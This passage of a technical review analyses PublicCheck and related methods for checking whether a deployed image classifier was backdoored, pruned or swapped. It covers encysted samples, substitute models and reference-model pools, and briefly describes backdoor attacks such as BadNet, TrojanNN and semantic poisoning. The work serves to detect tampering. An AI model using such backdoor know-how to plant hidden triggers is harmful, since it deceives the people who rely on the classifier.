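PublicCheck has one design for a few reference samples and one for a substitute model. Both use an autoencoder, which Wang and colleagues train before they design any samples. The autoencoder represents each image as a list of numbers, called its latent code. For handwritten digits, it is a variational autoencoder, as in Kuttichira and colleagues' method. The training penalises poor reconstructions and statistical dependence between the numbers in the code, so that each number ideally controls one visible feature, such as stroke thickness. Photographs need much longer codes, which a second type of autoencoder assembles from a list of learned entries. For faces, this autoencoder keeps shape and style in one part of the code and texture and colour in another, and PublicCheck changes only the second part.

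The few-sample design then goes through these steps for each reference sample:

1. Encode the image, decode it again, and note the label that the original model gives the decoded image.
2. Search for a small change to the code that makes the original model label the decoded image differently.
3. Draw random changes close to that one and decode each of them into a candidate image.
4. Discard the candidates that look unnatural and pick one of the others at random.
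5. Store that image with the original model's label for it.

Wang and colleagues call the resulting images encysted samples, because together they enclose the decision boundary. Inner samples keep the label from the first step and outer samples have a new one, so the two lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

For the second step, let δ be the change to the code and p_c(δ) the probability that the original model gives class c for the decoded image. If y is the label at δ = 0, the search tries to reduce the loss

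L(δ) = max(0, log p_y(δ) − max_{c≠y} log p_c(δ)).

The loss is the gap in log-probability between the first class and the most likely other class. When the probabilities are 0.60 for "stop" and 0.40 for "yield", the loss is 0.41. At 0.55 and 0.45 it is 0.20. It reaches zero at a tie and stays zero everywhere beyond the boundary, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a small change. A search that starts at δ = 0 and stops as soon as the label changes will usually find a fairly small change, though not necessarily the smallest.

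Since the verifier cannot differentiate the original model, it estimates the slope of the loss with a natural evolution strategy. It tries n random changes δ_1, …, δ_n from a normal distribution with centre μ and standard deviation σ, and computes

g = (1/n) Σ_k L(δ_k) (δ_k − μ) / σ².

The centre moves away from changes with a high loss. The new centre is μ − αg, where α is the step size. Each trial takes one query.

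Suppose one number in the code controls how far the top of a handwritten 4 closes, so raising it gradually turns the 4 into a 9. Suppose also that the loss is max(0, 1 − 2δ), which puts the boundary at δ = 0.5. Let σ = α = 0.1, and for simplicity let the two trials in each step fall exactly 0.1 below and above the centre.

| Step | Centre μ | Loss at μ − 0.1 | Loss at μ + 0.1 | Estimated slope g | New centre |
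|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | −2 | 0.6 |

At 0.6 the model classifies the image as a 9 and the search stops, 0.1 past the boundary. The verifier then draws its candidates from a normal distribution around 0.6. With σ still at 0.1, only 16% of them would be inner samples. If α were 0.01, the search would take 27 steps and stop at about 0.504, and 48% of the candidates would be inner samples. The verifier therefore needs more queries to get a balanced set close to the boundary. Wang and colleagues report how many seconds it takes to make a sample but not how many queries.

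A digit's code has only about 10 or 20 numbers, so a modest number of trials can give a usable estimate of the slope. A face's texture code is much longer, so the estimate will be noisier for the same number of trials.

### The filter for natural-looking images

The fourth step compares each candidate with about ten genuine images from its class. It measures distance with LPIPS, which compares two images by their features inside an image-recognition network, weighted to match human judgements of similarity. For each class, Wang and colleagues use the average distance between the genuine images as a threshold. A candidate passes only if its distance from every genuine image in its class is within that threshold.

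The filter compares each candidate with genuine samples of the class that the original model assigns to it. If a 4 has become an outer sample and the model now classifies it as a 9, the filter compares it with genuine nines. About a quarter of the candidates pass.

Wang and colleagues support their claim that the samples look natural with example pictures and LPIPS scores, but they report no test with human viewers. The scores are weak evidence because they also used LPIPS to train the autoencoder and filter the images, so the surviving images were bound to score well. Hoque and colleagues found that a dishonest provider can often recognise test inputs, which is another reason for caution.

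### What the experiments found

The tests cover MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs that the classifier sorts into male and female. They use LeNet for MNIST, ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and VGG-16 for FFHQ, all of which were already established designs in 2022.

Wang and colleagues made backdoored models in three ways. BadNet adds a trigger to some of the training images and gives them the attacker's label. TrojanNN designs the trigger to activate particular neurons, and the clean-label attack poisons images without giving them wrong labels. Each backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. They also pruned the models, removing about 15% of the weights from the digit classifier, 20% from the CIFAR-10 classifier and 24% from the face classifier, and then retrained the remaining weights. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

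The next table gives the detection rates. A dash marks a figure that they show only in a graph.

| Data | Backdoors, 1 sample | Backdoors, 2 samples | Pruning, 1 sample | Pruning, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | – | over 93% | – | about 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76% | 97.9% | 57% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | over 88% | 98% | over 90% | 98.6% |
| FFHQ | – | almost 100% | – | 98.0% |

(The same sentence that gives 98.6% for pruned CIFAR-100 models also gives "around 97%".) Five samples detected every modification on all four datasets, and four were enough on CIFAR-100.

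As a baseline, Wang and colleagues used randomly chosen training images. Two of these exposed a backdoor less than 10% to 20% of the time, and a pruned model less than 10% to 15% of the time. If two images detect 20% of modifications, a single image detects about 10.6%, and a verifier would need 27 images for 95% detection. If two images detect only 10%, it would need 57. Even on cautious assumptions, two to six encysted samples reach 95% detection, so searching for them clearly reduces the number of samples needed.

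How well PublicCheck works depends on the modification. The default backdoor settings include 50 passes of retraining at a learning rate of 0.01, which can move the decision boundary a long way, and none of the tests involves a light adjustment. Hoque and colleagues tested one in which only the last layer changed, and PublicCheck's samples rarely changed label. Even for backdoors and pruning, they measured lower rates than the single-sample figures for CIFAR-10 in the table.

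PublicCheck got better results in another test. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDBF*, compared it with their own method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With one sample, PublicCheck detected 82.4% of backdoors and 79.6% of pruned models, but only 42.5% of models with a lightly retrained last layer. It beat He and colleagues' sensitive samples, which need the weights, on eight of the nine modifications tested. A search by queries can therefore keep up with that white-box search. But He and colleagues' method is older than PublicCheck, and Bai and colleagues report better results with a newer white-box method.

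Wang and colleagues also compare the two methods, and found them about equal against backdoors. On pruned CIFAR-10 models, they report detection rates of 98.0% for two encysted samples and about 84.4% for two sensitive samples, and say that even ten sensitive samples did not reach 100%. But He and colleagues had already published a rate of 84.44% for two sensitive samples on CIFAR-10, with a different network and a different kind of compression. The match may be a coincidence. But if the figure comes from the earlier paper, the two methods were tested on different models, and the apparent advantage of encysted samples could come from their being tested on a modification that was easier to detect.

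They explain the gap by suggesting that gradient-based samples may respond least to the weights that pruning removes. Pruning removes weights that contribute little, judging by signals such as activations, and gradient-based samples rely on similar signals. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment tests it. They also expect pruning to be easier to detect than a backdoor, because it changes more weights, and say that their results confirm this. With a single sample on CIFAR-10, however, pruning was detected less often than backdoors (57% versus 76%).

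PublicCheck also claims that larger networks and tasks with more classes are easier to check, because their boundaries are more complicated. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet figures fit this, but some of the best results are for the face task, which has only two classes. The four datasets differ in network, image size and autoencoder as well as in the number of classes, so these tests cannot show which differences explain the results.

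### Two samples do better than the formula predicts

One sample detected 57% of the pruned CIFAR-10 models. If samples respond independently, two should detect

1 − (1 − 0.57)² = 81.5%,

but Wang and colleagues report 98.0%. For the CIFAR-10 backdoors the formula predicts 94.2% from the single-sample rate of 76%, and they report 97.9%. There is no such excess on CIFAR-100, where 88% for one sample predicts 98.6% for two and the reported figure is 98%.

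Differences between the modified models cannot explain the excess, because they make detection worse than the formula predicts. Two samples can exceed the formula's prediction only if the second tends to change label when the first does not. For detection to rise from 57% with one sample to 98% with two, both labels would have to change in only 16% of cases, compared with 32% for independent samples.

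The boundary-straddling pairs of Gao and colleagues have this property by design. PublicCheck also produces samples on both sides of the boundary, so a set with one inner and one outer sample might work similarly. But its published algorithm doesn't pair them. It takes each sample from a different reference image and chooses at random among the candidates that pass the filter. Two such samples usually lie near different parts of the boundary, so an inner and an outer sample would complement each other only if both parts tended to shift in the same direction.

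A test of the noise scale σ gives some indirect evidence. A small σ keeps the candidates close to the boundary, while a large one scatters them. The next table compares the reported detection rates, averaged over MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FFHQ, with those the formula predicts from the single-sample rate.

| Noise scale σ | 1 sample | 2 samples, predicted | 2 samples, reported | 4 samples, predicted | 4 samples, reported |
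|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1% | 87.8% | 95.7% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 (default) | 59.0% | 83.2% | 94.9% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 44.5% | 69.2% | 87.9% | 90.5% | 93.6% |
| 0.5 | 30.3% | 51.4% | 53.4% | 76.4% | 79.8% |

At the largest noise scale, two samples do almost exactly as well as the formula predicts. Pairing would produce this pattern, because two images on opposite sides of the boundary help little if both are far from it. The default row also suggests pairing. The second sample catches 88% of the cases the first misses, the third catches only 37% of what remains, and the fourth catches 81%. A set built from pairs would gain most whenever a sample completes a pair. At a noise scale of 0.1, however, the fourth sample catches only 33% of the remaining cases, which doesn't fit, so pairing remains a guess.

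Wang and colleagues don't discuss the excess. They say each additional sample may test a different part of the boundary. That explains why detection rises with more samples, but it would at best make the samples independent.

Some other figures in PublicCheck are also hard to reconcile. In a test that combines MNIST and CIFAR-10, one sample detects 59.0% of backdoors on average. If the rate for CIFAR-10 is 76%, the rate for MNIST must be about 42%, yet the caption describes the results on the two datasets as very similar. The formula predicts 66% for two samples if one detects 42%, but PublicCheck reports over 93%. The two-sample rates for backdoors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FFHQ average about 97%, while the default row gives 94.9%.

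The claim of 100% detection with five samples needs similar care. Each reported detection rate is an average over 1,000 repetitions, and Wang and colleagues made and selected new samples each time. If one sample detects a modification 59% of the time, five independent samples would miss it about 12 times in 1,000. As in He and colleagues' experiments, the repetitions vary the samples more than the modifications, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many separately modified models they used. They tested three kinds of backdoor and one kind of pruning, which is a narrow basis for guaranteeing that the method will detect future changes.

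A cautious verifier can ignore the two-sample results and plan from the single-sample detection rate. At a rate of 57%, the verifier needs four samples for 95% detection and six for 99%. At 42%, it needs six and nine. These numbers are small, so for modifications like the ones in these tests, the unexplained excess matters less for choosing the number of samples than for judging how far to trust the other figures.

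### The data behind "a few samples"

Wang and colleagues normally start from fewer than 20 reference samples, three to four times as many as the fingerprint samples they want, though their example uses 20 for a set of four. But the autoencoder also needs natural images to train on, and for this they set aside 20% of each dataset, which is 12,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 14,000 for the faces. These images are easier to collect because they need no labels, but there are hundreds of times more of them than the reference samples in the method's description.

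PublicCheck suggests that a verifier could use similar public images in place of the original model's data, and that an autoencoder trained on FFHQ would also work for other sets of faces. In the experiments, however, the 20% used to train the autoencoder comes from the same dataset as the other images, so the autoencoder is never tested on unfamiliar ones. Public photographs of faces and road signs are plentiful, but someone checking a classifier that looks for flaws in one factory's castings may find nothing suitable. An autoencoder trained on other pictures might decode the castings so badly that the samples no longer resemble the service's normal inputs.

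Wang and colleagues call the autoencoder the method's bottleneck and say that it improves with more data. They mention a possible remedy, an image-augmentation technique that other researchers used to make a generator trained on 100 images match one trained on a full dataset. They leave its use in PublicCheck to future work.

The filter needs its own genuine images, about ten per class, which comes to roughly 100 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100. For most classifiers, this is more than the search needs. A verifier with only a few samples could skip the filter, but then nothing would keep odd-looking images out of the set.

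In one experiment, Wang and colleagues took their reference samples from only some of the ten classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and averaged the detection rates over the three backdoor attacks.

| Classes with reference samples | 2 samples | 3 samples | 4 samples | Samples needed for a reported 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 94.1% | 97.8% | 7 |
| 2 | 94.4% | 94.8% | 98.1% | 6 |
| 3 | 94.6% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 6 |
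| 5 | 94.8% | 96.8% | 99.3% | 5 |

The verifier needs only two more queries when its starting images come from one class instead of five. This is probably because these backdoors shift the boundary almost everywhere, so samples from any one class can detect them. If a modification affected only two of the ten classes, samples from another class could easily fail to detect it. The experiment also restricts only the starting images. The autoencoder still learns from the 20% set aside, and the filter still needs genuine images from whatever class an outer sample ends up in.

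### Scores, time and the original model

The search that Wang and colleagues describe needs class probabilities, but the other steps need only labels. A verifier could also search with labels alone. If one number in the code controls the thickness of a stroke, the verifier could raise that number until the label changes and then narrow down the point by bisection, as with a blend of two photographs. The decoded image would still look like a digit. But when the code has thousands of numbers, the verifier can't tell from labels which ones to change to reach the nearest part of the boundary, and a random direction may distort the image a good deal before the label changes. Wang and colleagues don't test this variant.

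Once the autoencoder is ready, making samples is quick. On a laptop with a graphics card, making one sample that passes the filter takes 2.3 seconds for MNIST, 2.07 for CIFAR-10 and 9.1 for faces at the default noise scale. Reducing the noise scale to 0.01 raises these times to 7.1, 7.8 and 44.4 seconds. Without a graphics card, a face sample takes 59 seconds at the default scale and nearly four minutes at 0.01. Each query in the later check takes less than 0.2 seconds.

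Wang and colleagues generated 100 sensitive samples from face images and selected the best ten by neuron coverage, which took about 369 seconds per selected sample. They compare this with "around 1s" for PublicCheck. But PublicCheck takes about one second per face sample only at a noise scale of 0.5, where a single sample detects 30.3% of modifications. At the default scale it takes 9.1 seconds, which makes it about 40 times faster, rather than the several hundred times their comparison implies.

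Neither figure includes training the autoencoder, which takes hours for images of 256 × 256 pixels. In three hours, a verifier with the weights could make 29 selected sensitive samples at 369 seconds each, enough for several checks. PublicCheck saves time when many people run checks and each needs fresh samples. Wang and colleagues designed it for that situation and recommend using each sample only once, so that a provider cannot prepare for it.

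Producing fresh samples over time requires continued access to the original model, because each new reference image needs its own search and every finished sample needs a label from the original. The independent server that makes and stores the samples must therefore be able to query a trustworthy copy long after the developer has handed the model to the provider. It cannot safely query the public service instead, because the service may already be running a modified model, and the server would store that model's labels as correct. The developer could keep the weights secret by giving the server a sealed executable that returns probabilities. If the developer hands over an ordinary model file, the server has the weights, and Bai and colleagues see almost no practical advantage in designing the samples without them.

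## PublicCheck with a substitute model

In PublicCheck's other design, the verifier trains its own network for the same task, the substitute model, and searches on that instead of the original model. It also makes an attacked version of the substitute, for example by adding a backdoor. The verifier can run both networks as often as it likes and compute their gradients, and it looks for small changes to a genuine image that make the two networks classify it differently. It hopes that the original model and a modified copy of it will also classify these changed images differently.

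### A search between two boundaries

As in the few-sample design, the verifier changes an image's latent code. Let δ be the change to the code and y the substitute's label at δ = 0. Let p_c(δ) be the substitute's probability for class c on the decoded image, and q_c(δ) the attacked substitute's. Wang and colleagues minimise

L(δ) = max(0, log p_y(δ) − max_{c≠y} log q_c(δ)).

The search may only use changes that stay within a maximum size and leave the substitute's label at y. Its loss compares the substitute's confidence in y with the attacked substitute's confidence in the best alternative, whereas the few-sample loss measures the gap between two classes in one model.

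Suppose again that one number in the code controls how far the top of a handwritten 4 closes. The substitute switches from 4 to 9 at δ = 0.52, and the attacked substitute switches at 0.46. Suppose also that both models' probabilities follow equally steep S-shaped curves. The substitute's probability of a 4 is then p_4 = 1/(1 + e^(20(δ − 0.52))), and the attacked substitute's probability of a 9 is q_9 = 1/(1 + e^(−20(δ − 0.46))).

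| δ | Substitute's probability of a 4 | Attacked substitute's probability of a 9 | Loss | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.917 | 0.231 | 1.38 | 4 and 4 |
| 0.47 | 0.731 | 0.550 | 0.28 | 4 and 9 |
| 0.49 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0 | 4 and 9 |
| 0.51 | 0.550 | 0.731 | 0 | 4 and 9 |
| 0.53 | 0.450 | 0.802 | not allowed | 9 and 9 |

The labels already differ at 0.47, but the smallest change with zero loss is 0.49, halfway between the two boundaries. That is a good place for a test image, because a small error in the position of either boundary won't put the image on the wrong side of that boundary.

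The search works in only one direction. If the attack had moved the boundary outwards, from 0.52 to 0.58, the loss would reach zero only at 0.55, where the substitute already classifies the image as a 9, so no permitted change would bring it to zero. The verifier would have to start from an image of a 9 instead, because the boundary would have moved closer to it.

With more than two classes, a zero loss doesn't guarantee that the labels differ. The substitute might give the old label 35%, more than any other class, while the attacked substitute gives it 50% and another class 36%. The loss is zero because 36% exceeds 35%, yet both networks predict the old label. The verifier can catch such cases by comparing the two labels.

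### How the samples fare on the original model

The verifier then draws and filters candidates around the change it found, as in the few-sample design. Whether the candidates detect anything depends on two other boundaries, the original model's and the deployed model's.

Suppose the original model switches its label from 4 to 9 at 0.50, and someone has modified the deployed model so that it switches at 0.44. Only candidates between 0.44 and 0.50 will change label. The table gives the share of candidates in that range for the few-sample design and for two substitutes whose attacked versions show the same 0.06 shift. For the few-sample design, we assume the search stops exactly on the original's boundary.

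| Search | Centre of the candidates | Detecting share, noise scale 0.05 | Detecting share, noise scale 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-sample design | 0.50 | 38% | 50% |
| Substitute with its boundary at 0.52 | 0.49 | 42% | 84% |
| Substitute with its boundary at 0.60 | 0.57 | 8% | 0% |

A good substitute helps because its attacked version shows which way the boundary is likely to move. The few-sample search finds the boundary but not this direction, so it puts half of its candidates on the side where the attack changes nothing. The benefit of a good substitute is small at a noise scale of 0.05, which scatters the candidates widely, and large at 0.01. A poor substitute is worse than none, and reducing the noise only concentrates the candidates in the wrong place.

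The attacked version's boundary can also shift in the opposite direction from the real modification's. If the real modification moved the original's boundary out to 0.56, the share for the better substitute would fall to 34% at the larger noise scale and 16% at the smaller one. The few-sample design would stay at 38% and 50%.

### What the verifier still needs from the original

The stored labels must come from the original model, because the substitute would label some images differently even if nobody had changed the deployed classifier. The naturalness filter also uses the original's labels. A substitute can therefore replace knowledge of the original in the search, but the verifier still needs access to the original, the autoencoder and some reference samples.

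The substitute design needs much less from the original model than the few-sample design. The few-sample search uses the original's class probabilities and, according to Wang and colleagues, generally takes fewer than 100 steps. They don't state how many trials each step takes, but with ten, a full search would use up to 1,000 queries for one reference sample. In the substitute design, the original only has to label the candidates. If about a quarter of them pass the filter, as in the few-sample design, each finished sample takes about four queries. A verifier who can get only labels from the original, or can make only a few queries, might choose a substitute for this reason alone.

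The verifier could also use those labels to correct for a badly placed substitute. In the example with the substitute's boundary at 0.60 and a noise scale of 0.05, only 8% of candidates get the label 4 from the original, but 94% of those would detect the modification. Keeping only the candidates with the old label would take about 12 label queries for each one kept. Wang and colleagues don't include this step. It would discard the samples that detect outward shifts, and it may work much less well when the code has thousands of numbers instead of one.

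### Detection at the same number of queries

Wang and colleagues tested the substitute design on the same three backdoor attacks and on pruned models. They mostly report the results as gains over the few-sample design. Where they do, the table shows the few-sample rate plus the gain, treated as percentage points. A dash marks a result they give no number for. The 42% single-sample rate for MNIST is implied by their average over two datasets.

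| Data and modification | 1 sample: few-sample | 1 sample: substitute | 2 samples: few-sample | 2 samples: substitute | 5 samples: both designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, backdoors | about 42% | about 64% | over 93% | over 94% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, backdoors | 76% | about 87% | 97.9% | about 99% | 100% |
| FFHQ, backdoors | – | – | almost 100% | – | 100% |
| MNIST, pruning | – | 15 to 20 points higher | about 97% | – | 100% |
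| CIFAR-10, pruning | 57% | 72% to 77% | 98.0% | – | 100% |

If the gains are relative instead, the single-sample detection rates with a substitute model are lower, about 84% for CIFAR-10 backdoors and 66% to 68% for pruning. Either way, the stated gain for pruning cannot apply to CIFAR-100, because the few-sample design already detects more than 90% of pruned models there with one sample.

The gain is clear with one sample but shrinks to about one percentage point with two. The few-sample rates have a standard deviation of 1.9 to 2.3 points in the test that averages over MNIST and CIFAR-10, so a one-point difference could easily come from the choice of attacks or datasets.

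The unusually high two-sample rates may also hide some of the substitute's benefit. A cautious verifier might ignore them and plan from the single-sample rates, assuming independent samples. A substitute then reduces the number of samples needed for 95% detection from six to three for MNIST backdoors, from three to two for CIFAR-10 backdoors, and from four to three for pruned CIFAR-10 models. At $1 per 1,000 queries, this saves a fraction of a cent per check, which would hardly cover the cost of training two extra networks. Wang and colleagues also consider the few-sample design more reasonable, because both designs detect everything with five samples and the few-sample design assumes nothing about the model.

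A substitute model could matter more for modifications that are hard to detect. At the per-sample detection rate that Hoque and colleagues measured, a 95% chance of detecting a retrained last layer requires at least 121 PublicCheck samples. If a substitute doubled that rate, 60 would be enough. But Wang and colleagues tested the substitute design only on modifications that five samples already detect, so nobody knows whether it would help with harder ones.

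### Which attack made the attacked substitute?

The attacked substitute gives the search an example of a modification, but Wang and colleagues don't say how they made it, referring only to the substitute's "attacked versions". Perhaps they gave the substitute the same backdoors as the models they tested and pruned another copy for the pruning test. If so, the verifier knew in advance what kind of modification to look for, and the gains show how well the method works when the verifier guesses that correctly.

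Alternatively, the experiments may have used backdoored substitutes throughout. The gain of 15 to 20 points on pruned models would then be good news, because samples designed to detect backdoors would also have detected pruning, a very different kind of modification. The two possibilities lead to opposite advice for a verifier that cannot predict how a provider might change a model, and the published results don't show which is true.

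A fair test would make the attacked substitute with one kind of modification and check models changed in other ways, for example by using a backdoored substitute to check quantized models. MiSentry's collection of modified copies would need the same kind of test, but the few-sample design would not, because it uses no example of a modification.

### A substitute trained on the same images

Wang and colleagues say that a substitute may have a different structure from the original model, and that training one on "similar training datasets" is practical. They trained their substitute on the same 80% of each dataset as the original, so their experiment doesn't test a substitute trained on data that is only similar.

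An outside verifier would rarely have that data, because a hospital's scans or a car maker's road photographs are often as confidential as the model. The developer could train a second network on the same data and give that to the verifier. But the second network would be about as accurate and just as useful to a competitor, so a developer that guards the original's weights would have little reason to share it.

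In Wang and colleagues' proposed arrangement, the independent server already has the original model and can run the few-sample search directly. Using a substitute would add work without removing the need to trust the server with the original.

Two networks trained on the same data still have different boundaries if they start from different random weights. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues retrained models with the same structure and data but new random starts, made fingerprint samples for them, and used the samples to check the models against one another. They report 100% accuracy with five samples in every case. The check can therefore detect a provider that swaps the original for an equally good copy. The result also means that a retrained model often labels images near the original's boundary differently, even though it is about the closest substitute anyone could train without the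 original's weights or answers.

The substitute design may still have worked because backdoors and pruning moved the boundary much further than the distance between twins. In the handwritten-digit example, a substitute that was off by 0.02 worked well when the shift was 0.06. Suppose instead that a modification moves the original's boundary only from 0.50 to 0.49, and the same attack moves the substitute's from 0.52 to 0.51. At a noise scale of 0.01, 34% of the few-sample design's candidates would reveal the change, but only 6% of the substitute's would. If real boundaries behave like this, a substitute helps least with small modifications, which are the ones the verifier most needs help detecting.

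### What happens with a less similar substitute

No published test of PublicCheck varies the substitute's training data. The closest evidence comes from research on transfer, which measures how often an image altered to mislead one model also misleads another.

In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained 102 VGG-19 networks on the same CIFAR-10 data from different random starts, using two as substitutes and the other 100 as targets. For each substitute, they altered 100 photographs in 100 ways each. The results are especially relevant here because the altered images lie very close to that substitute's decision boundary. They then compared corresponding images from the two substitutes and checked whether both misled a given target or both failed to. The outcomes agreed 80% of the time, but mostly because many images misled no target. Without those images,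 the outcomes agreed only 27% of the time. A verifier that retrained its substitute from a new random start might therefore get samples that work quite differently.

In two related experiments, Katzir and Elovici measured how often images made to mislead one network also misled its twins. The average was 36% on CIFAR-10 and 8% on MNIST. If a twin's boundary were equally likely to lie a little nearer or farther away, images just across the first network's boundary would mislead the twin about half the time. The lower rates suggest that the twins' boundaries usually lie farther out, probably because a search for the smallest change finds places where the first network's boundary is unusually close. PublicCheck's substitute design also looks for the smallest change, so its samples could lie well inside the old class on the original model, and a modification would have to move the boundary a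 long way to reach them.

Transfer also depended heavily on the starting photograph. On CIFAR-10, the rates for different alterations of the same photograph had a standard deviation of 0.19 on average, compared with 0.45 over all the images. A verifier using a substitute model should therefore probably make its samples from many reference images instead of one.

But transfer is only indirect evidence that an altered image is a good fingerprint sample. An altered image transfers if the second model also changes its label, however far past the boundary the image lands. A good fingerprint sample must lie close to the original model's boundary, on either side. An image that transfers can therefore be useless as a fingerprint, because it may lie so deep in the new class that a modified model gives it the same label as the original model does.

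Katzir and Elovici also tried their MNIST images on random forests, which combine many decision trees. The images misled the forests 74% of the time, compared with 8% for twin networks. Forests may be easier to mislead, since a forest's boundary is very unlikely to resemble the network's more closely than a twin's does. Transfer rates also don't predict PublicCheck's gains from the substitute, since transfer between twins was lower on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, while the substitute helped more on MNIST. This comparison is loose because the two papers used different networks.

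### Matching the way the original was trained

Two newer studies suggest that the verifier should know whether the developer hardened the original, for example by training it on altered images so that small alterations no longer mislead it. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine transfer methods on 181 image classifiers. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, built ordinary and hardened versions of 36 architectures and tested transfer between some of them on ImageNet. The table gives the increase in the target's errors for the first study, using its middle-ranked hardened substitute, and the target's total error rate for the second.

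| Substitute | Target | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | Awad and colleagues, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | +71.4 points | +33.2 points | 67.1% |
| Hardened | Ordinary | +20.9 points | +8.2 points | 73.4% |
| Ordinary | Hardened | +2.5 points | +1.7 points | 51.9% |
| Hardened | Hardened | +9.0 points | +4.2 points | 86.8% |

In both studies, a hardened substitute transferred better to a hardened target. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the hardened substitute added about three and a half times as many errors as an ordinary one. But Fenaux and colleagues found no clear relation between how well a hardened substitute resists alterations and how well it transfers to other hardened models.

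For ordinary targets, Fenaux and colleagues got far more transfer from ordinary substitutes, while Awad and colleagues got slightly more from hardened ones. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Awad and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, four times the limit in Fenaux and colleagues' ImageNet tests, and had hardened their models only against changes of up to 2 levels. PublicCheck changes texture or stroke shape through the latent code and sets no limit per pixel, so neither experiment matches its conditions closely.

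Architecture also matters. Awad and colleagues found strong transfer between small and large models of the same family, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, even when both had ordinary training. They warn that an attacker facing an unknown model can't count on having a closely related one. A verifier may be in a better position, because it can ask the developer which architecture the model uses and whether it was hardened. The answers would reveal far less than the weights, and they could help the verifier choose a better substitute.

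### A substitute that learns from the original's answers

A verifier without the training data can still collect its own images, have the original model label them, and train a substitute on those labels. The original model only has to return labels. For a training set the size of CIFAR-10's, this takes 50,000 queries, or about $50 at $1 per 1,000.

To find a way to recognise stolen copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, compared models trained on the original's labels with models trained independently on the true labels. On their fingerprint samples, models trained on the original's labels gave the same answer as the original 85% of the time, compared with 42% for independent models. Images from another source could even be an advantage, as models trained on the original's labels for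 a different collection of images in the same ten classes agreed with the original more often than those trained on CIFAR-10 images, although they were slightly less accurate.

These figures probably overstate how well the approach works, because Lukas and colleagues designed the samples to separate the two groups of models. They also tested an older method, IPGuard, whose samples lie close to the original's boundary and so are more like PublicCheck's. On those samples, training on the original's labels made almost no difference. Models trained that way agreed with the original 17.6% of the time, and independent models agreed with it 16.3% of the time.

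## A pool of reference models trained by an authority

Some verifiers have no original model to compare with. A regulator may want to know whether a company trains its customers' classifiers honestly, even though nobody has approved any particular model. Or a developer may be allowed to retrain an approved model every month. In both cases, the verifier needs to know whether a model behaves like an honestly trained one.

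In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) tested a way to check whether a provider has tampered with a model it trained for a customer. A consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer, sends the provider a dataset with exact training instructions, and gets a trained model back. It also trains a pool of reference models on its own computers, some using the same instructions and some with a backdoor. If the provider's model is too unlike the clean reference models, the authority concludes that the provider has tampered with it.

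To plant one of the backdoors in this study, a dishonest provider might add pictures of fruit to the training data and label them "horse". The model would then classify fruit as horses but otherwise work normally. These backdoors have no trigger pattern, and K-Arm, a detector that searches for small triggers, did no better than guessing on five of the six main pools.

### The same model, or an honest one

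The authority can't verify the provider's model by checking whether its weights match those of a clean model, because training starts from random weights, shuffles the data, and runs on parallel hardware that can round numbers differently each time. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that image classifiers trained repeatedly with the same recipe disagreed substantially, even on correctly classified images. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) treats each training run as a random draw from an unknown distribution of models. The authority uses its clean models as a sample from that distribution and tests whether the provider's model could be another draw. It needs several clean models because a single substitute can't show how much honestly trained models differ.

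Fingerprint samples react to this harmless variation, as PublicCheck's tests on retrained networks showed, so the two kinds of check can give opposite answers. Berta and colleagues rejected IPGuard, the older boundary-based method, because it reacts to the same variation.

| What happened | Fingerprint samples from the original | Pool of reference models |
|---|---|---|
| The provider added a backdoor to the approved model | Alarm likely | Alarm if the change exceeds the normal variation between training runs |
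| The provider swapped the approved model for an honestly retrained copy | Alarm likely | Usually no alarm |
| The approved model already had a backdoor | No alarm | Alarm likely |
| The developer cut training short before approval | No alarm | Alarm possible |

### Measuring the distance between two models

Berta and colleagues run two models on the same images and compare their logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities. If z and z′ are the two lists of logits for an image, the distance for that image is

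d = 1 − (z · z′) / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖).

This distance is zero when the lists point in the same direction. Logits of (4, 1, 0) and (8, 2, 0) have a distance of zero, while (4, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 0) have a distance of 0.53. It was more reliable than the other distances tried, including one that counts only differing labels.

They then combine the distances for all the images into one number. The standard deviation worked best overall, probably because a backdoor in one class affects only some of the images. Suppose the distance between two models is 0.1 on each of 100 images, and a backdoor raises it to 0.8 on ten of them. The average rises only to 0.17 and the median stays at 0.1, but the standard deviation rises from zero to 0.21.

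A model's score is its median distance from the clean models in the pool. The poisoned models are used only to set the threshold.

### Making images by inverting the model

The authority doesn't know which images would activate a backdoor, so Berta and colleagues search for them inside the suspect model. They start from a training image of class y, such as a horse, and record the signals h that enter the model's last layer. They then look for different signals ĥ that minimise

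γ cos(h, ĥ) − q_y(ĥ),

where cos(h, ĥ) is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of signals, q_y(ĥ) is the probability that the last layer gives to class y, and γ is 0.1. The search therefore favours signals that are unlike those of a real horse but still produce the label "horse".

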